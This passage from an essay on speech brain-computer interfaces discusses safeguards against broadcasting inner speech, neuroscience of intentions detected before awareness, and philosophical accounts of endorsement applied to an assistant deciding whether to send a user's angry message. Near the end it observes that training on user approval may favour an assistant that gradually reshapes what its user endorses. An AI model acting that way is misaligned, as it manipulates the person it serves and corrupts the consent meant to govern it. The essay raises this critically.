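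They find guidance control much harder to build than executory control. To steer a sentence as it forms, the user would need continuous feedback and very fast decoding, which would probably require more prediction by the language model. Trying to give the user more control could therefore let the model determine more of the sentence. They also question whether a veto counts as guidance, since stopping a sentence does not change it into the one the user wanted.

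More control over output generally means slower speech, and users may not want the same balance between the two all day. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest letting users switch between a fast setting for getting dressed with a care partner's help and a stricter one for discussing consent to a medical procedure.

### Four safeguards

Developers can restrict the device to attempted speech. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder to output phonemes for attempted sentences and silence for inner ones. In offline tests, it decoded attempted speech about as well as an ordinary decoder and produced no output during most inner speech. But they have not shown this in live use, and participants had been asked to think the inner sentences used in training, so the decoder may be worse at ignoring spontaneous thoughts. The restriction also prevents users from communicating through inner speech, which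 the participants who tried both kinds of decoder preferred because it took less physical effort and looked more natural.

Kunz and colleagues tested a keyword for people who do want an inner-speech device. The device releases nothing until it detects "chittychittybangbang", which they chose because hardly anyone would think it by accident. Bennett silently said 40 sentences with the keyword in front and the same 40 without it, and the device responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials.

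This is a good first result, but it is weak evidence of how the device would perform over a whole day. Only 40 trials lacked the keyword, and even a perfect record on those would be compatible with a false-opening rate of up to about 7 percent. The researchers also built the language model with a 50 percent probability that a sentence contains the keyword. That matched the test, but the keyword would be much rarer at home. Lowering the probability to match real use will make the device open by mistake less often, but it will also miss more real keywords. The gate also did not improve the accuracy of the sentences it released, in which 43 percent of the words were wrong even with a vocabulary of 50.

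A separate go-signal uses a different kind of brain activity or movement to mark the speech that the user wants to release. Attempted hand movement is a good candidate because decoders can distinguish it well from attempted speech, and gaze is another. A go-signal can greatly reduce accidental releases if the two signals fail independently. The device in the earlier example had 58 false activations a day. If it released output only when a click followed within five seconds, and there were 1.74 false clicks an hour, as at the strict setting in Candrea and colleagues' study, a false click would coincide with a false activation about 0.14 times a day, or once a week. Some real commands would also fail. If the click detector caught 94.9 percent of real clicks, about 180 of the 190 detected commands would get through. The estimate of one accidental release a week would be too low if one event,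 such as an electrical disturbance, could trigger both signals.

The user can also give the go-signal after reading or hearing a draft. This lets them catch misread words as well as private ones, but van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that it makes conversation much slower and less continuous. Harrell's system works roughly this way, since he chooses whether to have his text read aloud.

With a veto, the device releases its output by default, so the user spends no effort when the output is right but has to notice an error and react in time to stop it. People can often cancel a movement they have prepared, but a BCI veto needs its own detectable signal. Even the faster click in Candrea and colleagues' study took 0.68 seconds to appear. At Harrell's 56 words a minute, the device would release about two thirds of a word in that time, and more while he was noticing the mistake. If the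 device speaks directly, the stop signal may also interfere with the user's next sentence. The man in version A was lying awake and may not have been looking at the screen, and a device with only a veto would have treated his inaction as consent.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it costs | Who cannot use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech only | Most inner speech, including silent rehearsal | The effort of trying to speak each time | People who find attempts exhausting or can no longer make them consistently |
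| Keyword | Noise and inner speech while the channel is closed | An extra phrase to think, and some missed openings | People who cannot produce the phrase reliably in inner speech |
| Separate go-signal | Noise and rehearsal with no matching signal, and misread words if the user reviews a draft | A second action, and a slower conversation if there is a review | People without a second signal they can control |
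| Veto | Any error the user notices in time | Constant attention | People who cannot follow the output or signal quickly enough |

No safeguard suits everyone, and the same person may need a different one as an illness progresses. The Dutch participant had controlled a computer with her eyes before she came to rely on her implant, and later her attempted hand movements stopped producing a usable signal. A go-signal based on gaze would have stopped working for her first, and one based on attempted hand movements some years later. Complete paralysis does not by itself rule out restricting the decoder to attempted speech, as the man who could move only his eyes showed, but his result came from single words in a short series of tests.

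### Once the channel is open

A keyword protects thoughts only while the channel is closed. In Bennett's test, the keyword released one sentence, and the next trial started with the channel closed. With this design, a user in conversation would have to think "chittychittybangbang" before every sentence. Leaving the channel open until the user closes it would be quicker, but it would expose every stray thought in between.

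Suppose the man uses the keyword to open the channel and ask his sister when she is coming to visit. While he waits for her reply, he thinks about the quarrel again and rehearses what he would like to tell his brother. The keyword has worked correctly, but the channel is still open, so the system sends the rehearsal to his sister. A second word to close the channel would help only if he remembered to use it before his mind wandered. A time limit would reduce the risk but not remove it, since a thought can intrude in the middle of a sentence.

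Requiring a go-signal for each message deals with version B more completely. If the man rehearses his words but gives no signal, the device sends nothing. He can still think through a quarrel in words without anyone else learning of it, as long as the device does not falsely detect a signal.

In version C, the man wants the message to go, so he gives the signal by thinking the keyword or attempting the hand movement. If the device shows him a draft, he approves it, and if it gives him time to veto the message, he lets the time run out. Every safeguard works correctly, and the brother receives the message despite what the man had told the assistant on a calmer day.

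## Intentions detected before the user is aware of them

A go-signal or a veto works only if the user knows what the device is about to do. Brain recordings can contain signs of an action before the user is aware of intending it, so a device that responds to those signs may act before the user can approve or stop the action.

A decoder detected some of Nancy Smith's intentions before she was aware of them. Smith had played the piano until a car crash in 2008 paralysed her from the neck down. *Implicit mechanisms of intention* (Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual piano that the researchers built for her at the California Institute of Technology. They recorded from her posterior parietal cortex, a region behind the motor cortex that helps plan movements. They trained the decoder on finger movements she made in response to cues, then assigned each movement to a key. Smith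 could play simple tunes this way, such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", according to Scientific American. But she told the researchers that sometimes "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it", and it seemed to her that the decoder knew the tune.

Her case fits none of the three versions of the message to the brother. She wanted to play, and the notes belonged to the tune, so the decoder had apparently not mistaken noise for a command. But the notes came before she had tried to play them.

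### The readiness potential

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that the voltage over the brain's motor areas slowly becomes more negative before a spontaneous movement, often starting a second or more in advance. They called this the readiness potential. Researchers record it with electroencephalography (EEG), using electrodes on the scalp. They align many recordings at the moment each movement began, then average them.

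In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues compared when the readiness potential began with when people became aware of wanting to move. Participants watched a fast-moving clock dial and made a small hand movement whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the dial had been when they first felt the urge. The readiness potential began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary movement unconsciously and that the feeling of deciding comes later. He thought the conscious mind could still veto the movement. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* explains that, in his view, someone who feels an urge to hit another person can still suppress it.

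Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a different explanation for the build-up. They proposed that in a task like Libet's, the brain raises its motor activity to just below the level that triggers a movement, then lets random fluctuations determine the exact moment. Their model is a leaky accumulator, which in its standard form changes as follows over each short time step Δt:

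x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k·x(t))·Δt + c·ξ·√Δt

Here x is the level of activity, and I is a constant upward push that represents the person's general intention to move at some point. The leak k pulls x back down, more strongly when x is higher. The last term adds random noise, where ξ is drawn again at each step and c sets the size of the noise. Without noise, x would settle at I/k. If I/k is below the threshold for moving, the person moves only when noise pushes x over the threshold.

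Brain activity at each moment starts from its previous level, so the effects of random noise persist, and activity that has just crossed the threshold was probably already high a moment earlier. Researchers who average only the stretches that end in a movement will therefore see a smooth rise, even though the early part of it was not directed at moving. The average excludes similar rises that faded away. On this interpretation, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, roughly when people report the urge to move.

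Schurger and colleagues tested the model by having sixteen participants do Libet's task, but on some trials participants had to move as soon as they heard an unpredictable click. If activity fluctuates all the time, responses should be fastest when it happens to be near the threshold already. As predicted, the voltage in the half second before the click was more negative ahead of fast responses than ahead of slow ones, even though participants could not have been preparing for the click because they did not know when it would come.

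This is good evidence that fluctuations affect when people move, but Schurger and colleagues say it does not prove that the readiness potential consists of them. Later work also counts against treating the early build-up as the start of a conscious intention. *Probing for intentions* (2025) found that when probes interrupted people, the build-up beforehand was unrelated to whether they reported preparing to move.

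If the build-up shows a decision already made, a device that acts on it early only saves time. If the build-up is partly drift, the device will also act on rises that would have faded. Schurger and colleagues suggest that this is why the readiness potential has been a poor trigger for BCIs that let users choose when to act.

The choice in Libet's task is also unusual because nothing depends on when a person moves a finger. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments that found no readiness potential before more deliberate choices. Sending a message to a brother is a deliberate choice, so designers should not assume that a device will detect a readiness potential before it.

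### What Smith had already decided

Aflalo and colleagues followed up Smith's remark with three experiments on the same part of her brain. The first also included a second paralysed participant. A cue specified whether to shrug a shoulder or try to squeeze a hand, but the participants chose when to do it and used Libet's clock to report when they felt the urge. Neural activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge, but it had started to change much earlier, as soon as they received the cue.

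The second experiment tested whether this activity depended on Smith's own choice. Before each cue she privately decided whether to take part in the trial, and she took part in 65 percent of 286 trials. The cue produced activity specific to the movement when she had opted in, but when she had opted out, that activity either did not appear or quickly died down. Tyson Aflalo said in Caltech's *New Insights into the Neuroscience Behind Conscious Awareness of Choice* that the signals "were not making the choice for Nancy". They helped carry out a choice she had already made. *The performance of mind* (2026) makes a similar point about Libet's participants, who had agreed to move before any readiness potential began and became aware late only of the exact timing.

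In the third experiment, the researchers let Smith choose freely among three movements and told her to move as soon as she had decided. In the half of cases where she paused longest between movements (at least 1.9 seconds), they could begin to decode her next movement at about the time she was making the current one. This suggests that the brain can queue up a movement well before the person is aware of choosing it. But Smith did not report when she made each choice, so this conclusion assumes that she moved as soon as she decided, as instructed.

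These results also explain how a decoder can act too soon. A simple classifier compares the current activity with examples of resting and moving, and picks the nearer one. After the cue, activity in the parietal cortex settled about halfway between the resting pattern and the boundary at which the classifier switches to "moving". It then drifted closer to that boundary before the participant reported any urge, so the classifier could switch too soon. Unlike random false clicks, its early outputs matched the movement the participant was planning. Aflalo and colleagues speculate that such early planning may be why the piano seemed to play by itself.

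They then corrected the timing with a hidden Markov model, a decoder that infers which of several unseen stages a process has reached. Its output matched the time when the participants said they had meant to move. They concluded that the timing of the device's action relative to the user's intention "can become an algorithm design choice". This result is important for developers, but the model was built around the stages of this task. A person at home does not get a cue followed by a waiting period, so a decoder there would have less structure to rely on.

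### The felt moment of intention

Most speech and cursor implants record from the motor cortex, which is closer to the muscles. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex...*, recorded from this area in one tetraplegic man using 96 electrodes. When his BCI detected that he intended to close his hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles and the hand closed around a ball. A tone sounded 300 milliseconds later. Over 12 sessions, he used a clock to report when he had intended to move, when his hand had moved, or when he had heard the tone.

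This arrangement let the researchers close his hand when he had not intended it, or detect his intention and leave the hand still. When he intended to move but the hand stayed still, Noel and colleagues found that average neural firing began to rise 14 milliseconds after the moment he said he had formed the intention, with an uncertainty of about 120 milliseconds either way. Firing in the motor cortex therefore roughly coincided with the felt intention, whereas earlier studies had found activity in areas further upstream well before it.

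The decoder, which combined signals from many electrodes, gave an earlier sign. Its output for intended and unintended movements diverged 1,100 milliseconds before the hand moved, about half a second before the reported intention. This does not show that the decoder could have predicted each movement that far ahead, because the researchers aligned the recordings to the movement, which in the intended trials was triggered when the decoder's output crossed a threshold. Schurger's point about selection also applies, since some of the gradual rise could come from averaging only the stretches that ended in a crossing.

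The man's reports are also difficult to interpret. He placed his hand movements and the tones about half a second earlier than they had occurred. If he made the same error about his intentions, they came later than he said, and the firing would have preceded them after all. The time he reported for an intention also varied with whether his hand then moved. When it moved, he placed the intention about 600 milliseconds before the movement. When the researchers disabled the stimulation, he placed it about 800 milliseconds before his hand would have moved.

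If a developer adjusts a device to act exactly when the user reports feeling the intention, these results suggest that the device's own behaviour could shift those reports. The results come from a single experienced user, and Noel and colleagues say that others need to confirm them.

### Stopping a predicted movement

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can still cancel a movement after a decoder has predicted it. The group describes the experiment in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of its work. Ten people played a game against a computer, using a button on the floor. They won a point if they pressed it while a light was green and lost one if they pressed it after the light turned red.

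In the first stage, the light turned red at random times, and the researchers used the EEG recordings to train a classifier to detect the readiness potential. In the next two stages, the computer turned the light red when the classifier predicted a press. The predictions worked fairly well. Players pressed before the light turned red in about two thirds of trials when the timing was random, but in only about one third when the computer was predicting their presses. A sensor on the calf measured when the leg muscles became active.

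| When the red light came | What usually happened |
|---|---|
| More than 200 milliseconds before muscle activity | The person did not move |
| From about 200 milliseconds before until muscle activity began | The person began to move but could still stop before pressing |
| After muscle activity had begun | The person increasingly often completed the press |

Some trials were ambiguous because they ended with a red light and no movement. The person might have cancelled a movement or might never have been about to make one. To find out, the researchers ran 40 percent of the trials in the later stages silently, meaning that the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the person moved. When the light did turn red that early, people hardly ever moved, so they must often have cancelled in time. A second brain signal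 of movement preparation, separate from the readiness potential, was also present in the ambiguous trials but not when the red light was random.

The experiment therefore suggests a point of no return about 200 milliseconds before the muscles become active, after which people could not avoid starting the movement. Another method puts this point at about 130 milliseconds, according to *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time*. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues expect it to vary from trial to trial and think it may be impossible to locate in any single trial. They therefore warn against using such predictions to trigger any critical action, which would take away the person's chance to reconsider.

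The participants were stopping in response to a red light, which is simpler than changing one's mind. They could also move their legs, whereas for a paralysed user the point of no return depends on the device rather than the muscles. The user can cancel until the device acts, and the developer decides how much evidence the device needs before acting.

### An error signal before a wrong selection

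In unpublished work, Synchron researchers used AI to detect a brain signal that occurs just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen, according to Scientific American. The device can therefore detect the mistake slightly before the user notices it. An ordinary error-related potential occurs later, after an event that the person registers as a mistake.

Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, said the system could use the signal to anticipate the user's next move. Correcting the mistake automatically would save time, but the device would be acting for the user. Oxley asked whether users will ever enable a feature "to act on their behalf without their consent".

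A user who switches on automatic correction has consented to the feature, but not to each correction. How much this matters depends on what the device does when it detects an error. Suppose it detects one as Rodney Gorham, the Synchron user who texted his wife, is about to select "send". If the signal is wrong, holding the message means he has to select "send" again, while choosing a different recipient means the message goes to someone other than his wife. The signal seems to show only that a selection is wrong, which is a reason to pause but much weaker support for any particular replacement. Synchron has not published error rates, so nobody outside the company can judge how often even a pause would be mistaken.

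### The argument against acting early

These experiments support an argument against letting a device act on preparatory activity:

1. A person who is preparing an action can still cancel it, or the preparation may fade.
2. A device that acts on the preparation produces the result before either can happen.
3. The device therefore forecloses a choice that the person still had.

The cancellation experiment supports the first premise for simple movements, and Schurger's model adds that some preparation may have faded without anyone cancelling it. The second premise is true of any result the user cannot undo, so it applies more to a sent message than to a fan. The conclusion that a device should not act early also depends on the premise that it should not take away choices without the user's agreement. Most people would accept that premise for messages and wheelchairs, though perhaps not for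 every note in a tune.

One reply is that ordinary actions also begin before the person is aware of them. When someone reaches for coffee while reading the newspaper, nobody thinks her arm moved against her will. If her brain may start an action without her conscious approval, it seems arbitrary to forbid a device from doing the same.

The comparison leaves out the time between preparing a movement and making it, when a person can still cancel. In the cancellation experiment, people could hold back a prepared movement until about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. A device that acted a second ahead would remove most of that time. But the reply is right that people do not need to be conscious of every movement for it to be voluntary. Aflalo and colleagues point out that people type and perform other practised skills without being aware of each movement, so a device may have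 to decode implicit signals to reproduce these skills. Smith had decided to play the tune, and each note was part of carrying out that decision. Her early notes are therefore much less troubling than an early message would be, since writing a sentence does not commit a person to sending it.

A second objection is that waiting makes the device slow. The delay matters for a wheelchair user who needs to brake or someone playing a computer game, but it matters little for most communication. At Casey Harrell's speed of 56 words a minute, a ten-word message takes nearly 11 seconds, so sending it half a second earlier would save less than 5 percent of the time.

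Early signals can also be more accurate, which may tempt developers more than speed does. Li and colleagues used recordings from monkeys to control a simulated robot that grasped cubes. They found that premotor activity from before the cue to move was enough to produce complete grasps, and in one recording it produced more of them than activity from after the cue. But the monkeys had a fixed target and a strong reason to reach for it, so the result does not show how often a person at home prepares to reach for something and then decides against it.

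### Readying the device without starting the action

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a compromise, as part of a wider argument that such systems should owe their users a duty of loyalty and care. A device could use preparatory activity to become more sensitive, so that it responds faster once the conscious intention appears, but it must not start the action on that activity alone. For instance, a robotic arm could work out a path to the cup while its user is preparing to reach, then wait for the attempt. The arm would respond sooner, and the user could still cancel. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have not built or tested such a system, and their rule leaves some difficulties unresolved.

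If the device becomes sensitive enough, the preparatory signal can in effect start the action. Suppose a device clicks when the odds that the user wants a click reach 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. While the user is idle, the odds might be 1 to 1,000, so the signal of an actual attempt would have to multiply them by 9,000. If preparatory activity raises the odds to 1 to 1, the attempt signal only has to multiply them by 9. If preparatory activity raises the odds to 9 to 1, the device clicks without any evidence of an attempt. A developer could prevent this by requiring a minimum strength of attempt signal, regardless of preparatory activity.

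The rule also requires the device to distinguish a conscious intention from the preparation that precedes it. The output of Noel and colleagues' decoder rose gradually, with no obvious mark at the moment the man became aware of his intention. A developer would probably have to use the attempt to move or speak as a substitute for awareness. This seems reasonable because people can usually tell when they are trying, but the device would still be inferring awareness from effort.

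Bhattacharjee and colleagues also want the device to check periodically that its interpretation of preparatory signals agrees with the user's conscious intentions, and to recalibrate if it does not. Users cannot check this themselves, because they are unaware of the signals and cannot see how the device interprets them. The check could work like the silent trials in the cancellation experiment. The device would record what it expected the user to do, take no action, and see whether the user did it. If the user then completed 70 of 100 predicted actions, a device that acted on every prediction would have taken 30 actions that the user did not carry out. A device that had already acted could not collect this evidence, because it could not observe what the user would have done without it.

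Preparing the device must also have no effect that the user or anyone else would notice. Planning a path inside the software is harmless, but showing the man a draft of an angry message might encourage him to send it.

The rule is least convincing for skills like Smith's. Applied strictly, it would have held back every note until she consciously tried to play it, which is not how pianists play. In Caltech's account, Aflalo suggested that decoding subconscious signals might help users by reducing mental effort. Smith could have chosen a tune, let the decoder play ahead within it, and kept a way to stop it. An early note would then have been part of something she had asked for, and a wrong one would have affected only a few bars of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star".

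## What it is to endorse a desire or an intention

Nancy Smith chose to play the tune. The man in version C also chose to send his brother the angry message, but he would reject the act on reflection. Since the early 1970s, philosophers have tried to explain how someone can do what he wants and still act against himself. They disagree about this message, and a device would need different evidence to apply each of their accounts.

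### Desires about desires

Most later accounts of endorsement respond to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Gary Watson's 1982 collection *Free Will*). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the first-order desire that moves a person to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

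Some second-order desires are not volitions. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, to understand them better, without wanting the craving to lead to taking the drug. A man who has spent years giving in to his brother might want to be able to feel angry at him without wanting to act on the anger.

Frankfurt's main examples are three addicts who have the same physical condition and take the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so when he takes the drug, the craving moves him against his will even though it is his own desire. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The wanton addict has no preference about which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt also counts animals and very young children as wantons, and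 he thinks adults sometimes act wantonly, on desires they have never formed a view about.

A decoder would have trouble telling these three addicts apart, because they all do the same thing out of the same craving. Detecting inner conflict would not separate them either, since Frankfurt allows that a wanton might both want the drug and want to refrain, without a preference about which desire should win. Similarly, a device might detect that the man hesitated before sending his message, but he could have been struggling against his anger or just have had two inclinations, one stronger than the other.

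On the 1971 account, the verdict on version C depends on how the man regarded his anger while he composed the message, which the story doesn't say. If he was ashamed of it and wanted not to give in to it, he resembled the unwilling addict. If he was glad to be angry at last and wanted the anger to move him, he endorsed the message when he sent it, whatever he had said on a calmer day. If he never considered whether he wanted the anger to move him, he acted wantonly.

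### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire in the conflict, with no special authority over the others. The man may want to send the message and also want not to be moved by anger, but this doesn't explain why the second desire should represent him better than the first. He could be as indifferent to it as a wanton is to his cravings. A third-order desire would raise the same question, and so would a desire of any higher order.

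Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that when someone commits himself decisively to a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson found this arbitrary if it just means refusing to go on asking. If the commitment itself is what makes a desire endorsed, endorsement doesn't depend on the hierarchy of desires, and people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

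Watson's alternative is to separate desiring something from valuing it, which means judging it good or worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet and yet see nothing good in doing so. Watson explains the difference with decision theory, in which a rational agent chooses the action a with the highest expected desirability:

D(a) = Σ P(s | a) · V(s)

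Here V(s) is the value of a possible outcome s, P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does a, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. On a view that Watson associates with Hume, reason does the calculation but has no part in setting the values. On the view he takes from Plato, reason also sets the values, through the person's judgment of what is good. The squash player's urge then adds nothing to V, so his other reasons don't have to outweigh it.

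The difference between a small weight and no weight matters for an assistant that weighs its user's desires. Suppose it values peace with the brother at 5 points and counts the man's anger at four tenths of its strength. Anger of strength 10 adds only 4 points in favour of sending the message, so the assistant holds it back. Anger of strength 20 adds 8 points, so the assistant sends it. But if the anger is no reason at all to send the message, it should never change the decision, however strong it gets.

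The man's case is probably milder than the squash player's. He may see some value in telling his brother the truth, but more in not doing it at two in the morning. Watson allows for this because he thinks a desire can be stronger than the value a person places on its object. Watson also accepts that an unsatisfied desire may cause distress, but he treats this as a reason to get rid of the desire, which a person can often do without satisfying it. The man might be able to get rid of his by writing the message and leaving it unsent.

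Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that he would state, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as part of a good and defensible life. While it lasts, a strong desire can distort what a person says he values. If the man would insist at night that his brother deserved every word but deny it at breakfast, his view at breakfast is better evidence of what he values. So on Watson's account he did not endorse the message, even if he had no misgivings when he sent it. On Frankfurt's 1971 account, he did endorse it if he welcomed his anger.

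But a calm statement may not express a value either. Watson describes people whose upbringing has made them averse to divorce, although they see no justification for staying married. He thinks this aversion has no more authority than an appetite. The man's rule against angry messages could also come from his upbringing, perhaps in a family where nobody dared to complain. An assistant would have to know whether the man could defend the rule or would merely feel guilty about breaking it.

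### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt revised his account several times, and Peeters (2016) traces the changes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1988), Frankfurt compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the total forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once he has no doubts and expects no conflicting result. Similarly, a person who decides in favour of a desire without any remaining conflict makes it fully his own. By 1992 Frankfurt no longer required a decision and appealed instead to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance".

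In Frankfurt's later lectures, identification needs even less activity. *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2005) treats it as the default. People accept most of the desires they find in themselves, some gladly and some in "weary resignation", and so make them their own. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) add that, for Frankfurt, a person can identify with a desire without approving of it. The exceptions to the default are desires that come from nowhere, such as a sudden impulse to jump out of a window, and desires so objectionable to the person that he refuses to let them count. Frankfurt agrees with Watson that a rejected desire provides no reason to act, however strong it is.

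The default suits most of what an assistant does. Frankfurt's example of a trivial desire is an idle inclination to flick away a crumb, which a person is willing to act on but does not care about at all. Similarly, nobody needs to ask whether Rodney Gorham endorses his desire for cool air when he turns on a fan.

The default is less satisfactory for version C. The man's anger came from a real quarrel and, if he did not resist it, it was his own, so he sent the message freely. Frankfurt also says that to care about something is to want to go on wanting it, and that this gives a person's will some coherence over time. This idea suggests otherwise, since the man may care about his brother in this sense and have no wish to still be angry next week. But Frankfurt ties freedom of the will to harmony among a person's desires at the time of acting, and it is not obvious that a concern the man had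 lost sight of that night would disturb this harmony.

*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* (2022) raises a further problem, arguing that Frankfurt's approach gives too little basis for recognising the passivity of people who cannot or will not interpret themselves. This matters in practice for BCI users because exhaustion and low mood can also remove any inclination to change things. A user who lets the assistant's suggestions through because he is too tired to object would look satisfied with them.

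Other critics think that rejecting a desire can do harm. Peeters recounts an argument by David Velleman about the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father but repressed the hatred. In Velleman's reading, the patient fell ill because he tried to disown an emotion, which is roughly what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person can reject a desire he is fully aware of. The distinction is fair, but an assistant that held back every angry message could still help the man avoid a quarrel he needs to have. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* argues more generally against treating inner harmony as the mark of psychological health.

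Peeters also objects that a jealous impulse belongs to the person who has it, even if he rejects it. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires and Beliefs*, similarly allow that someone can recognise her shortcomings as her own without wanting them. The man could therefore admit that the message expressed his own temper without endorsing it.

### Plans and policies

Michael Bratman looks for a person's standpoint in that person's plans. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes how plans help people who have limited time to think. A plan settles a question in advance, raises further questions about means, and rules out options that don't fit. General policies do this for a whole class of situations, and some specify how much weight to give a certain kind of consideration in deliberation. An example is the policy "My anger at night is no reason to write to my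 brother."

This suggests an answer to Watson's question about authority. A passing second-order desire is just one more item in the man's mind, but a policy connects what he does on different days, because he refers back to it and fits his later plans around it. Bratman compares these connections to the continuities of memory and intention that make someone the same person over time, according to theories descending from John Locke.

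Bratman distinguishes governing oneself at a moment from governing oneself over time. At a moment, a coherent standpoint must guide the person's action. Over time, he must meet this condition at each relevant moment, and his plans must also link those moments together. Bratman uses Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he decides to stay, then reconsiders and leaves, each decision may express something he values, but he governs himself over time less than if he had kept to the first decision. The same could be true of a man who values peace with his brother by day and honesty by night.

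Bratman considers the challenge that perhaps a plan need only hold steady while the person still thinks the case for it is strong, which Sartre's young man never thought. So he adds an argument from acting together. People who share a project each intend that the others' intentions play a part in it and that their detailed plans fit together. Someone who decides in the afternoon how to answer questions at an evening interview, and then follows through, stands in a similar relation to himself. The analogy is partial, because the evening self cannot influence the afternoon one, but it explains why a person might value keeping to his own plans. The man's rule is much like the interview plan, since he made it while he could think clearly, to use when he could not.

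For Bratman, the rule in version C counts only if it was still part of the man's standpoint that night. If he had lost sight of it in his anger, he acted against his own policy, and sending the message was a failure of self-government. If he had reconsidered the rule and dropped it, he may have governed himself at that moment, though less well over time. Bratman says that Ulysses, tied to the mast while the sirens sing, is managing himself rather than governing himself. An assistant that enforced a rule the man had given up would likewise be managing him, and its justification would have to come from the authority of his earlier self.

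Stable plans are not always evidence of endorsement. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, gives the example of an unwilling addict who plans. The addict might save money for the drug and keep regular appointments with a dealer, and his intentions would be stable without being attributable to him. An assistant that treated regular habits as policies would misjudge him. De Mello Ribeiro, in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, makes the converse objection that people can be autonomous without any self-governing policies. Most users will never have stated a rule about their anger, and an assistant could not infer from this that they don't mind acting on it.

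### Endorsements with the wrong history

Someone else may have caused a person's endorsement. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson considers the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to like their place in it. These citizens might well have second-order volitions and act on them. Watson concedes that this is also a difficulty for his own account, since conditioning could produce a person's values too.

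Alfred Mele developed the problem in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) by comparing two imagined philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works tirelessly because, over many years, she has come to value her work above everything else. Beth is equally talented but has other interests until their dean hires brainwashers to replace her values with a copy of Ann's. Beth then endorses her new life as wholeheartedly as Ann does. Anyone who judges autonomy only by present states of mind must treat the two alike. Mele argues that Beth is not autonomous with respect to her new values, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to assess and change her own values.

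John Christman turned this thought into a test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He asks whether the person resisted the process that gave her the desire, or would have resisted it if she had paid attention to it. Her answer counts only if she can reflect on that process without self-deception or any influence that disables her reflection.

Frankfurt rejects any condition of this kind. He cares about a person's present effort to manage himself, not "the story of how we came to be" in that situation. His 1971 essay had already imagined a willing addict whose addiction someone else had deliberately caused. He thought the addict and the other person might both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same instant are each fully responsible for the light going on.

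Frankfurt is right that nobody chooses the upbringing that forms their first values, so if an endorsement needed a completely independent history to count, no one's would. But whether someone is responsible for what he does is a separate question from whose wishes an assistant should carry out. For the second question, the history of an endorsement is especially important because the assistant may have helped shape it.

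Suppose the man adopted his rule after months in which the assistant kept offering him gentler drafts, because users correct gentle drafts less often. He now sincerely supports the rule. If developers measure success by how often users endorse what the assistant does, training may favour an assistant that changes what its users endorse. Asking the man about his current desires, values or policies would not reveal the problem. A developer could apply something like Christman's test by showing him how the suggestions had shifted and asking whether he would have accepted them had he known. The same applies to the anger, if someone had worked to provoke it.

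### Huckleberry Finn's impulse

Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), doubts that considered judgment deserves its authority over impulse. Her best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave to escape is theft, and resolves to turn Jim in. When armed men ask about his companion, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

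Arpaly argues that Huck lies because his time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, though he never puts it that way. He therefore does not do the right thing by luck, and he deserves praise for the lie even though he rejects it on reflection. If he had been speaking through an assistant that held him to his resolution, it would have withheld the lie and the men would have found Jim.

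Huck judges that helping Jim is wrong, rather than merely feeling guilty about it, and would say so in a cool moment. So although Watson might reply that Huck's belief about slavery is only acculturation, like the aversion to divorce, that can't quite explain the case. Watson would do better to reply that acting well differs from governing oneself, and that Huck did only the first. Arpaly's example is compatible with this reply, but the reply implies that self-government can't be the only thing worth protecting.

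The man's anger could be like Huck's impulse. Suppose his brother has been taking money from his account, and the man's rule comes from a lifetime of being told not to make trouble. The angry message may then be his first proper response to how his brother treats him. To recognise this, an assistant would need to know what kinds of reasons move the man across many situations, and to judge whether his anger was justified. Huck learned his bad principles from people who were sure they knew right from wrong, so his example is also a reason to be wary of letting a machine make that judgement.

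### What each theory would ask of a device

| Account | Did the man endorse the message? | Evidence a device would need |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt in 1971 | Only if he wanted his anger to move him that night | His report, at the time, of whether he wants to act on his anger |
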